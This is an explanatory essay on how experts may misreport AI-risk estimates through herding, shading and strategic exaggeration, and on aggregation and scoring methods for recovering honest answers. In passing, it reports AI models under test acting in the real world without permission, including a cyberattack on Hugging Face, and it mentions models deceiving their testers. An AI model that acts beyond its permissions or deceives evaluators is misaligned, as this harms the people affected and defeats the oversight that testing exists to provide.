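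The argument carries over to experts. Suppose half of them are able, and all the able ones have the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The others' evidence is worthless. High and low risk are equally likely, the first expert has said "high", and the second has evidence that the risk is low. The table shows how likely readers will think the second expert is to be able, if they assume she is honest.

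| What the second expert says | If she turns out to be right | If she turns out to be wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High", agreeing with the first | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| "Low", contradicting the first | 53% | 13% | 33% |

When a second expert's evidence conflicts with the first expert's report and the two cancel out, she thinks she is equally likely to be right whether she agrees with him or not. If she agrees and both are wrong, readers can blame evidence that misled able people. If she disagrees, at least one of them must be guessing, and if she turns out to be wrong, readers will conclude that it was probably her. She therefore copies him, and readers who understand her motive learn nothing from her answer.

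Even if nobody ever learned the outcome, she would copy him, because readers would think she had a 60% chance of being able if she agreed with him and a 33% chance if she didn't.

*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that this kind of herding doesn't usually require able people to make similar mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. If able experts' evidence were independent, the second expert in the example would be indifferent between the two answers, but only because high and low risk were equally likely at the start. If accepted opinion had leaned even slightly towards high risk, she would have expected "high" to be the safer answer and copied the first expert anyway.

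Ottaviani and Sørensen also point out that in simple cases with independent evidence, cascades and reputational herding can produce the same sequence of choices. Knowing the order in which experts spoke is therefore not always enough to tell why they agree. Asking them anonymously what they believe might show the reason. In the examples above, the third expert in the cascade would say the risk is probably high, while the expert protecting her reputation would say she is undecided.

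### How shading compounds

Experts may also defer to a published average that other experts have shaded. Imagine a yearly survey whose respondents have all seen the previous year's average. Each expert forms her belief by giving that average a weight of *w* and her private evidence a weight of 1 − *w*, in log-odds. She then subtracts *d* before she reports. If *E* is what the experts' private evidence supports on average, and *M* is last year's published average, then

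average belief = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*E*

new published average = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*E* − *d*.

The published average stops changing when the new average equals *M*, which happens at *M* = *E* − *d*/(1 − *w*). Putting this into the first line gives an average belief of *E* − *wd*/(1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5, the published average settles 1.0 below the evidence, and the experts' average belief settles 0.5 below it.

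For example, if the evidence supports 20% and the last honest survey reported 20%, the next three surveys will report 13.2%, 10.6% and 9.4%. The reported figure will eventually settle at 8.4%, while the experts will sincerely believe 13.2%. Each expert shades her answer down by only 0.5 in log-odds, but other experts' shading has already lowered the belief she starts from.

This example uses invented values for *w* and *d* and assumes that experts don't correct for one another's shading. If they all knew *d* and added it back before deferring, their beliefs would match the evidence and the published average would be only 0.5 too low. AI experts would find this hard, because they disagree about whether their colleagues exaggerate or play down the risk.

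Deference doesn't distort the average when everyone is honest, since with *d* = 0 both beliefs and reports settle at *E*. But strong deference amplifies the effect of shading. If experts give others' numbers a weight *w* of 0.8, the same shading *d* of 0.5 leaves the published average 2.5 below the evidence in log-odds. If the evidence supports 20%, experts then publish 2.0% and believe 3.3%. Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates suggest that such weights are not absurd. If the people he defers to average 5%, his move from 50% to 15% implies a *w* of about 0.6.

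Suppose everyone with a *w* of 0.5 now decides to be honest. The next survey will show 13.2%, because that is what the experts believe, and the two after it will show 16.3% and 18.1%. Honest reporting eventually brings the published figure back in line with the evidence, but it only halves the remaining gap each year. With a *w* of 0.8, halving the gap takes about three surveys. Journalists would see several years of growing alarm and look for new evidence to explain it, although there would be none.

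Comparing public and anonymous estimates, as proposed earlier, would also miss part of the error. The gap between 8.4% and 13.2% would correctly show that experts shade their public estimates down by 0.5 in log-odds. But adding 0.5 back to the published average would recover only what the experts believe, which is still too low by another 0.5.

### Waiting for others to speak

Experts in a cascade come to believe what others say, whereas in preference falsification they only pretend to, so their hidden beliefs can come out suddenly. Kuran (1989) used this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, and later wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. For example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in a September 1977 study, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, privately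 doubted as late as the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position she would take in a secret ballot. In public, she weighs the rewards of supporting a side, which grow with its number of supporters, against the loss of integrity from misrepresenting her view. She ignores her effect on the outcome, since one voice among many hardly matters. As opposition to a regime grows, she eventually reaches a threshold where, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, she loses less by joining than by continuing to hide her view. People who dislike the regime most have the lowest thresholds.

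Suppose ten experts all say publicly that the risk from AI is 5%, but six of them believe it is 20% and only four believe 5%. One of the six leaves her job and no longer has a reason to hide her belief, so she says 20%. A second expert will say 20% once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to hear it from nine. Each statement therefore prompts the next until all ten say 20%, including the four who believe 5%. But if the third expert had been waiting for three colleagues instead of two, only two experts would have said 20%. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from an earlier survey of public estimates, because everyone was saying 5% in both cases.

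The last four experts to say 20% don't believe it. They say it because most of their colleagues already do, and 5% has become the embarrassing answer. The average belief is 14% throughout, so the public estimate was too low before the experts began switching and is too high afterward. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments persecute some of their own supporters because they suspect that many joined in the same way, having just seen how much of the old regime's support was insincere.

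In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran describes how people can stop hiding some views and start hiding others. Turkey's secular governments repressed Islam for decades, and the hidden resentment helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power in fair elections. His government then became repressive itself, and people began to hide other views.

Kuran's model needs some adjustment to apply to probability estimates. It has people choose between two camps and assumes that no one benefits from taking a position in between. But an expert who believes the risk is 20% can report 7% this year and 10% next year, checking the reaction each time, so a group of experts might reveal their beliefs gradually. The model fits better when experts face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to sign a letter or to say publicly that AI could kill everyone.

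### Interpreting a sudden run of warnings

The warnings of September 2026 look like the start of such a run, since several endorsements followed one resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that senior people had issued similar warnings for years with much less effect. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, 6.1 million people viewed his post complaining that safety had taken a back seat. Jacob Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Thresholds could explain the difference, because a protest that fails one year can succeed in another when slightly more people are ready to follow. Kuran told Mounk that the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation started the Arab Spring was not the first to set himself on fire.

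But people might also have followed Coxon without having hidden anything. Lichtenberg mentions "availability cascades", a term coined by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for beliefs that seem more plausible the more often people hear them. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the reaction is no evidence about the risk. Experts could also have changed their minds for good reasons. Nolan reports that AI models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had recently acted in the real world without permission, including in a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

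Public statements alone can't separate these explanations, but anonymous answers from before and after the run could. The figures below are invented.

| What happened | Anonymous estimate, before and after | Public estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Experts revealed hidden beliefs | 20%, 20% | 8%, 20% |
| Experts conformed to a new view | 8%, 8% | 8%, 20% |
| Experts changed their minds | 8%, 20% | 8%, 20% |

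In a mixed group like the ten experts above, public estimates would start below the anonymous ones and end above them. Detecting this shift requires the earlier anonymous answers. Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI, but that result would fit any row of the table.

Without earlier anonymous answers, researchers could ask experts what they used to think, but experts may misreport their past views as well as misremember them. Kuran observes that after a revolution people exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. An expert who has just adopted the fashionable view may likewise say she held it all along. Someone who hid her belief may prefer to say she changed her mind, to avoid admitting that she misreported her old estimate. Dated private messages would be better evidence than either claim.

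The timing and wording of a statement can help a little in telling whether an expert is revealing a hidden belief or following someone else. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He can't have been following Coxon, and he described a new doubt rather than one he had been hiding. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano said he *now* saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. He had already published high estimates in 2023, so his statement is at most weak evidence of hidden beliefs. The spread of the estimates may also help. If experts who join late are revealing what they have long believed,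 their estimates should vary. If they all give roughly the first speaker's figure, they are more likely to be copying it, whether or not they have come to believe it.

Even if anonymous estimates rose along with public ones, experts might have changed their minds because of new evidence or only because their colleagues sounded worried. An experiment could measure how far they defer. The next survey's organisers could show a random half of the respondents a summary of recent public estimates, then ask everyone for an anonymous answer. If the summary's average was 1 higher in log-odds than the estimates respondents would otherwise have had in mind, and the half who saw it gave answers 0.3 higher than the other half's, *w* would be about 0.3. Asking some people in each half to answer under their own names instead would show whether the summary also changed what they were willing to say in public.

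## Does asking more experts help?

A larger panel averages out independent errors but not an unknown shared offset, as an earlier section showed. Panel size can also change how far each expert shades her answer. In a panel of three, an expert who exaggerates may push the policy further than she wants. In a panel of a thousand, her answer can't move the policy that far, so she has less reason to hold back.

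### Small polls and large ones

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) models a policymaker who polls people who want different policies and who each hold a private piece of yes-or-no evidence. Their answers are cheap talk, and the policymaker interprets them knowing how people with different aims behave.

To apply the model to AI, suppose each expert has run one test on an AI system, and the test gives an alarming result with probability θ. A legislator wants the strictness of his rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, to equal θ, and starts out considering every value of θ equally likely. Each expert wants the strictness to be θ + *b*, where *b* = 0.05. If *n* experts answer honestly and *y* of them report an alarming result, the legislator sets the strictness to his best estimate of θ, which is (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so changing one answer moves the strictness by 1/(*n* +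 2).

With three experts, one answer moves the policy by 0.2. An expert whose test was reassuring expects the truth to leave the policy 0.05 below her ideal and a false alarm to leave it 0.15 above, so she tells the truth. With 98 experts, a false alarm moves the policy by only 0.01, all of it in the direction she wants, so she lies. Honesty is an equilibrium only if a lie would overshoot her ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it:

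1/(*n* + 2) − *b* ≥ *b*, or *b* ≤ 1/[2(*n* + 2)].

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) derives a similar condition for groups whose members all advise one another. With a bias of 0.05, at most eight experts can all be honest, and their answers remove 80% of the legislator's uncertainty. In the earlier model of one adviser, an expert with the same bias knew θ exactly but removed only 81%. With a bias of 0.01, the limit on group size rises to 48.

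*What's in a poll?* (Burke and Taylor, 2008) found a similar pattern in pre-election polls, where respondents may lie to influence how others vote. Honest answers can be an equilibrium in a small electorate, but not in a large one.

### Centrists and extremists

Large polls can still be informative if the experts' biases differ. Morgan and Stocken found that respondents then divide into centrists, whose aims are close to the policymaker's and who answer truthfully, and extremists, who give the answer that suits their cause whatever their evidence. As the poll grows, a smaller bias is enough to make someone an extremist, so the share of centrists shrinks towards zero. But the number of centrists keeps growing, and in the limit the policymaker learns the truth.

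Suppose the experts' biases are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25 and the legislator knows each expert's bias. By the condition above, about 13 out of 100 experts can be honest, and their answers remove 87% of his uncertainty. With 1,000 experts, about 43 can be honest and their answers remove 96%. With 10,000, about 140 can be honest and their answers remove 99%. Asking more experts does help, but asking a hundred times as many gets him about eleven times as many honest answers.

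The legislator needs to know a lot about the experts to read such a poll. Suppose he can't tell who is a centrist, but knows that 40% of respondents always say yes, 40% always say no and 20% are honest. If θ is 0.30, he should expect 46% to say yes, because 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.46. He can work back from 46% to 0.30, whereas a naive reader would take the 46% at face value. With 1,000 respondents, the naive reader would quote a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the margin for θ is about 15 points because the legislator has to divide any sampling error by 0.20. If he is wrong about the extremists, and 45% always say yes while 35% always say no, the same 46% means θ is 0.05.

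The policymaker must also hold fairly moderate views compared with the experts he polls. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that, as the number of experts grows, he approaches the truth only if enough of them lean each way. If every expert wants rules at least 0.05 stricter than he does, no more than eight can be honest, however many he asks. A policymaker who opposes nearly all regulation might therefore learn little from a survey of researchers who mostly favour it.

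Morgan and Stocken propose discarding answers from people whose observable characteristics mark them as strongly biased, as Rausser and colleagues (2008) describe in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*. This effectively shrinks the poll, so the remaining respondents again have to worry about overshooting.

### Exaggerating on a scale

AI surveys usually ask for a probability, which leaves much more room for exaggeration than a yes-or-no question. Rausser and colleagues study a panel whose members report on a bounded scale. A fixed rule averages the reports without correcting them. Each member has a bias, which is the amount by which she wants the result to differ from the average of everyone's true evidence. The biases are publicly known, all different, and add up to zero.

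If a respondent wants to raise the mean by 2 points and everyone else is honest, she has to exaggerate by 20 points in a panel of 10 and by 200 points in a panel of 100. A 200-point exaggeration is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so in the larger panel she answers 100 whatever her evidence.

The others won't stay honest either. Suppose one of two respondents wants the mean 2 points higher than their evidence supports, and the other wants it 2 points lower. The first reports 4 points above her honest answer. The second then reports 8 below hers, 4 to cancel the first's exaggeration and 4 to lower the mean by 2. The first moves to 12 above, the second to 16 below, and so on until one of them reaches an end of the scale. Rausser and colleagues prove that in equilibrium all respondents except at most one have some chance of being stuck at an end. In small panels with equally strong opposing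 camps, extending the scale beyond the range of honest answers doesn't help, because respondents exaggerate more to use the extra range.

As the panel grows, nearly all experts end up reporting 0 or 100, regardless of their evidence. Suppose the evidence is expected to average 30 and biases are spread evenly from −20 to 20. In a very large panel, about 36% of experts will report 100 and the rest will report 0, so the mean will be about 36. The mean would be the same if the evidence turned out to average 25 or 35.

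But without the conflict, when all respondents and the body that acts on their average want the same thing, honesty is an equilibrium in a panel of any size.

### Why the two models disagree

As the number of experts grows, the policymaker in Morgan and Stocken's model comes close to learning everything, whereas averaging the reports in Rausser and colleagues' model reveals nothing. Rausser and colleagues think the models differ mainly in the answers experts can choose from, since an expert who answers on a scale can exaggerate but one who can only say "yes" or "no" can't. But asking for answers on a scale and averaging them isn't enough by itself to destroy all the information.

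*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) also has people report probabilities to a fixed averaging rule. A group invests its money according to the average, and each member wants the investment to suit her own belief. The members know one another's beliefs but don't defer to them. Suppose five experts believe 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In equilibrium, the most worried expert reports 100%, the others report 0%, and the average is 20%. If they had believed 4%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, the two most worried would have reported 100% and the average would have been 40%. The average still rises with the experts' beliefs even though every report is false.

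In a large panel of this kind, the average report settles where it equals the share of experts who believe the risk is higher than that average. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, a median belief of 5% produces an average of about 18%, and a median belief of 10% produces about 24%. Either average would badly mislead a reader who took it at face value, but a reader who knew how the experts misreport could still tell which median belief produced it.

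The total loss of information in Rausser and colleagues' model depends on the assumption that each respondent draws her evidence independently from a distribution everybody knows. She therefore can't infer anything from alarming evidence about what the others have found. In a large panel her own evidence hardly affects the overall average, so she chooses between 0 and 100 purely according to her bias. Even if everyone answered honestly, the average would be almost predictable, because the differences between independent draws cancel out.

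AI experts' evidence isn't independent in this way. An expert who has watched a model deceive its testers will expect her colleagues to have seen similar things, so she is more likely to think the average is too low and try to push it up. If the danger is greater than people expected, more experts will see alarming evidence and more will say 100. So the average must depend partly on the danger, unless nearly all the experts are too biased for evidence to change which end of the scale they choose.

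Whether someone interprets the answers also matters. In Morgan and Stocken's model, the policymaker ignores answers that he knows people would have given regardless of their information. A centrist therefore doesn't have to offset the extremists, and her answer has enough influence that exaggerating could push the policy further than she wants. Under a fixed average, an extremist's answer counts in full, which gives the other side a reason to exaggerate.

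### Mean, median and truncated mean

A survey's organisers can reduce the reward for exaggeration by combining the answers differently. The table compares three rules for five experts who believe the risk is 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The truncated mean here drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

| What the experts do | Mean | Truncated mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 17.4% | 11.7% | 10% |
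| The expert who believes 50% says 99% | 27.2% | 11.7% | 10% |
| The expert who believes 5% says 99% | 36.2% | 26.7% | 20% |
| All shade by −1 in log-odds | 8.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if someone can move the result towards her sincere answer by misreporting. On a single question, the mean is manipulable in this sense but the median isn't. For example, an expert whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating.

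This guarantee covers experts who want the result to match their own beliefs. The expert in the third row believes 5% but wants a higher result, perhaps to win support for regulation, and she doubles the median by moving her report from one side of it to the other. Under the median, an expert with a policy aim does best to report the result she wants. If all experts want a result 1 higher in log-odds than they believe, they will all add 1, and the median will be 1 too high. But unlike the mean, the median gives them no reason to add more when the panel is larger.

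A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. According to Rausser and colleagues, earlier work by Grüner and Kiel found that the mean does better when biases are small and the median when they are large. Rosar (2015) found in *Continuous decisions by a committee* that the mean can beat the median among strategic respondents if the organiser chooses the range of permitted answers well and the respondents' information is uniformly distributed.

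A truncated mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, suits a panel in which a few people lie and the rest are honest. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) consider experts with yes-or-no evidence, of whom up to *k* may answer however they like, even after seeing everybody else's answers. If *k* is a small enough share of the panel, and the penalty for an error is proportional to its size, the best rule is to use a truncated mean that drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest answers. The remaining damage depends on the share of liars, not their number, so going from 100 experts to 10,000 doesn't reduce it if one in ten lies in both panels.

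When everyone is strategic, truncation does little to discourage exaggeration. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, analysed panels whose members each want the result to be close to their own preferred number. They looked for equilibria in which no group of members could do better by changing their answers together. In these equilibria, all members except at most one give the lowest or highest possible answer, unless the rule drops every answer but the median. For example, if five members want 5%, 15%, 25%, 65% and 85%, the first three say 0% and the others say 100%. The mean is then 40%, and the truncated mean, which drops one answer from each end, is 33%. Under the median rule, the result is 25%, the middle member's preferred number.

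An experiment tested this with 135 students in groups of five. Each student chose a number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer the group's result was to their own target. Under both the mean and the truncated mean, most answers were at the ends of the scale. Under the median, more answers were sincere, and the results were within 2.3 points of the predicted ones on average. The students knew one another's targets and could watch the answers change before time ran out. Survey respondents can't do this, so they may find it harder to exaggerate by the right amount.

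None of the rules helps in the last row of the table, where everyone shades in the same direction. The answers that remain after dropping the highest and lowest are still shaded, and so is the median. Dietrich and List note that a different percentile can compensate for a known bias. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds and everyone shades by −1, the 75th percentile of the reports equals the median belief. But an organiser who knew the size of the shading could add 1 to the median instead.

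### When the questions are connected

Even the median's guarantee is hard to keep when a panel answers several connected questions. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of powerful AI by 2050, the probability that it would then cause a catastrophe, and the overall probability of such a catastrophe, which is the product of the first two.

| | Powerful AI by 2050 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall |
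|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 16% |

The medians are inconsistent even though each expert's own answers are consistent. The first two medians are both 50%, which together imply a risk of 25%, but the median of the experts' overall risk estimates is different. The organisers could fix this by multiplying the first two medians and publishing 25%. Expert 1, who believes the risk is 9%, would then have a reason to lie about when powerful AI will arrive. If she says 0% instead of 90%, the first median falls to 20% and the published risk falls to 10%, which is close to her own estimate.

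Dietrich and List proved that no rule escapes this kind of problem entirely. Their theorem applies when the answers to three or more questions can conflict as a set although no smaller group of them conflicts. No rule can then be non-manipulable and also meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of individually consistent answers.
- Its own results are always consistent.
- It treats all experts alike.
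- If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of answers, and one camp's answers win, that camp would still win if the two swapped answers.

The theorem shows that some expert will sometimes have an opportunity to manipulate the result, not that she will take it. Dietrich and List point out that whether she does depends on what she knows about the others' answers and whether she cares about being truthful.

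The theorem doesn't apply to a survey that asks only for the probability of extinction, but it does apply to the AI Impacts question about five outcomes, because each respondent's answers must add up to 100%. Publishing a separate median for each outcome still protects against manipulation, but the medians may not add up to 100%.

### Do AI surveys fit these models?

All these models assume that respondents think about how their answers will change the result. In a survey of 1,000 people, someone who says 100% instead of 10% raises the mean by 0.09 percentage points. An expert who cares only about the result will still exaggerate for that small gain, but one who dislikes lying even slightly may not.

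Adding a cost of lying, like the one in Kartik's model of a single expert, reverses the effect of a very large panel. Suppose a respondent wants to raise the mean by *g* points, the others are honest, and exaggerating by *d* points costs her *cd*². She minimises (*g* − *d*/*n*)² + *cd*², which gives

*d* = *gn*/(1 + *cn*²).

If the expert doesn't mind lying, *d* is *gn*, as in the example of 20 and 200 points. If she minds a lie of 100 points as much as a result that misses her target by 1 point, *c* is 0.0001. If she then wants to raise the mean by 2 points, she will exaggerate by about 20 points in a panel of 10, 100 points in a panel of 100 if the scale has room, about 20 points in a panel of 1,000, and about 2 points in a panel of 10,000. By this reasoning, a survey of thousands of researchers may get more honest answers than a panel of a hundred. People may also exaggerate without calculating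 this, for instance to show which side they are on, and then the size of the survey makes little difference.

AI experts' biases probably oppose each other to some extent, since some fear a hasty ban and others fear that governments will do too little. But the published answers don't look as if nearly everyone pushed their estimate to 0% or 100%. In AI Impacts' general question about extinction, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more and the mean was 16.2%. At most about 13% can have answered 100%, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. At least a third of respondents must therefore have answered at least 10% but less than 100%. None of the published answers from the 2026 summit on existential security were 0% or 100% either.

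This is evidence against extreme exaggeration, but not against milder misreporting. An expert who wants to overstate the risk may expect readers to dismiss an answer of 100%, so she may give the highest number that still sounds sincere. If that number is 30% for most experts, the range they use is much narrower than 0 to 100%, and answers could cluster at both ends of it without looking extreme.

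Most readers of AI surveys seem to take the answers at face value, judging by how newspapers reported AI Impacts' 5% figure. That figure was a median, which gives respondents less reason to exaggerate than a mean does. But AI Impacts also publishes means, and respondents can't know which figure newspapers will report. Organisers could remove some of the temptation to exaggerate by announcing in advance that they will publish only the median.

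Unlike the policymaker in Morgan and Stocken's model, readers who want to decode the answers don't know how many respondents are centrists, and anonymity prevents them from looking up an individual's public positions. Organisers could ask respondents which policies they favour and compare the risk estimates of people with different aims. But a gap between the groups wouldn't prove that anyone had shaded their estimate, since people who honestly believe the risk is high have good reason to want stricter rules.

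## Can honest estimates be recovered?

Each remedy for shading addresses only some of the motives behind it. Anonymity, the easiest to offer, addresses concern for personal reputation, pressure from colleagues and fear of an employer, but only if respondents believe they are anonymous. In a small field, an expert who enters her employer, speciality and seniority on the form can reasonably doubt that. Anonymity also does nothing about the wish to influence the published result. Organisers could weaken that motive by withholding the result for some years, but most run surveys in order to publish.

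### Hiding answers behind a coin

*Randomised response* protects respondents even from the organisers. Each expert tosses a coin in private. On heads, she says truthfully whether her estimate is at least 10%, and on tails she says yes whatever she believes. Suppose 65% of respondents say yes. About half of all respondents got tails, so they account for about 50 of the 65 points. The other 15 or so come from the half who got heads, which means that about 30% of that half have estimates of at least 10%. The same should be true of the whole group.

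The coin adds noise. If *n* experts honestly answered a direct question, the measured share would have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70/*n*, or 0.21/*n*. With the coin, the share of yes answers has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35/*n*. The organisers double that share and subtract 1 to get their estimate, and the doubling quadruples the variance to 0.91/*n*. That is about 4.3 times the variance of honest direct answers, so with 1,000 respondents the margin of error is 6 percentage points instead of 3.

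An expert who says yes reveals little, because there is only a 46% chance that her estimate is 10% or more. But "no" proves that her estimate is below 10%, which could embarrass her among safety researchers. To avoid this, a second coin can decide between yes and no whenever the first lands tails, so that neither answer proves whether her estimate is below 10%.

Randomised response removes the same motives for misreporting as anonymity does, and it may fail if some respondents ignore the coin. If a tenth of respondents say no regardless of the coin and their beliefs, the estimate falls from 30% to 17%. In a direct survey, the same tenth would lower it only to 27%, so a sceptic who wants a low result has more influence when the coin is used.

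### Paying for accuracy

For most forecasts, organisers can make honesty profitable with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which an expert expects to earn most by reporting her belief. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes *q* and reports *r* expects a score of

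*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports *q*. If the organisers deduct $1,000 times the score from her fee, saying 8% when she believes 20% costs her $14.40 more on average than saying 20%.

Paying an expert according to a scoring rule gives her a reason to be honest if she cares about nothing else, but small lies cost her very little. Suppose overstating by *d* points costs her *d*²/10 dollars, and raising her report by one percentage point is worth $1 to her because of its effect on policy. She will then overstate by 5 points. If the organisers multiply the scoring payments by ten, she will overstate by half a point. Scoring can therefore reduce policy-driven misreporting, but how much the organisers must pay depends on how much the expert cares about policy.

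The larger problem with AI catastrophe is the timing of the payment. At a discount rate of 5%, $1,000 paid in 2100 is worth about $27 today, and an expert can't collect anything after extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser to estimate its risk of going bankrupt next quarter and will pay her afterwards. She should say zero whatever she believes, since she gets paid only if the firm survives. For the same reason, an expert who considers only the futures in which she can spend the money will minimise *r*² and report a 0% risk of extinction.

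Organisers don't have to check every forecast. If they can afford to repeat only one of ten scientific studies, they can ask for forecasts about all ten, then choose one at random to repeat and pay forecasters according to their accuracy on it. This works because the choice doesn't depend on the studies' results. Extinction forecasts don't meet that condition, because organisers can pay forecasters only if extinction doesn't happen.

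### Checking experts on short-term questions

Organisers can ask the same experts about events whose outcomes will soon be known. In its 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. Questions like this are closer in subject to catastrophe than benchmark questions are, and an expert who has exaggerated for years will eventually look wrong.

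So far, such checks have not helped to choose between risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters did. On four measures of AI progress, the experts also gave a higher average probability to what happened (24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters). But across all the questions with known answers, the institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

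Accuracy on these questions doesn't prove honesty about catastrophe either. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) analyses what a regulator can learn by paying a drug company according to the results of a small independent trial. Testing the drug on one patient is enough to get the company to reveal what share of patients it expects the drug to help, because the company maximises its expected Brier-type payment by reporting honestly. But no payment can distinguish between two beliefs that give the same predictions for the data the regulator will see. If two experts agree about every AI benchmark and accident before 2031 but put the risk of extinction at 1% and 30%, payments based on those events give neither a reason to reveal the difference.

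### Scoring answers against other answers

When organisers can't observe the outcome, they can pay experts according to what other experts say. The simplest version pays two people if their answers match. Lehmann points out that this rewards people for leaving out what only they know. In a game where pairs of players label pictures, for example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

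*Peer prediction* tries to elicit honest answers by scoring each expert's answer as a forecast of a colleague's. If an expert says that her evidence is alarming, the organisers calculate how likely this makes it that a colleague's evidence is also alarming, and score that probability against what the colleague says. To do this, they must know what all the experts believed before seeing their evidence, and nobody knows that for AI risk.

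The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids that requirement by asking each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Her score is

ln(*x̄*ₖ/*ȳ*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*x̄*ⱼ).

Here *k* is the answer she chose, *x̄*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose it, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share. The first term is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. In the second term, *y*ⱼ is her prediction of the share choosing answer *j*, and α is a positive weight. That term is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

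The formula rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose it is equally likely that 60% or 20% of experts privately put the risk at 10% or more. An expert who does so will expect 50% of experts to do the same, while an expert with a lower estimate will expect 33% to put the risk at 10% or more. Each therefore expects her own view to be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else is honest, the expert with the higher estimate expects to score 0.11 on the first term if she tells the truth and −0.19 if she lies. The expert with the lower estimate expects 0.05 for the truth and −0.28 for a lie.

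*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that divides forecasters into two groups and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully and report what they find, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the truth. In a trial, 1,284 online recruits forecast ten short-term quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some competed for prizes under reciprocal scoring, some under Brier scoring, and the rest knew they would not be scored. On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

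However, participants in that trial were predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters rather than one another's. The organisers paid the panel for accuracy about actual outcomes, and hardly anyone has a reason to misstate the price of oil. The trial shows that predicting accurate people makes others work harder, but it didn't test whether the method makes people more honest when they have a motive to shade their estimates.

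### If everyone expects shading

Suppose an expert believes 20% but expects the other group to shade its estimates down, giving a median of 8%. Reciprocal scoring then rewards her for reporting 8%. If the other group expects the same of hers, both will report 8%, and no one can score higher by being the only honest forecaster.

The truth serum doesn't remove a shared offset either. If everyone who believes 20% says 8%, everyone who believes 8% says 3%, and so on down the scale, each expert gets the same score as if they had all been honest. The formula uses only how many experts gave each answer and how many they predicted would give it, so renaming the answers doesn't change the scores.

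Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem of expected bias and suggest recruiting forecasters with excellent records, who will trust one another to be unbiased. That could work for a pandemic forecast, but on extinction, experts with excellent records on short-term questions can still expect one another to shade their estimates.

They also argue that a forecaster who has read an obscure article should use it, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they will all miss it. But if an employee of an AI company has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers, nobody outside the company may be able to find out. Reciprocal scoring then rewards her for ignoring her most valuable information. Despite these difficulties, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends the method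 for extinction risks, because ordinary forecasting tournaments get feedback on them too slowly.

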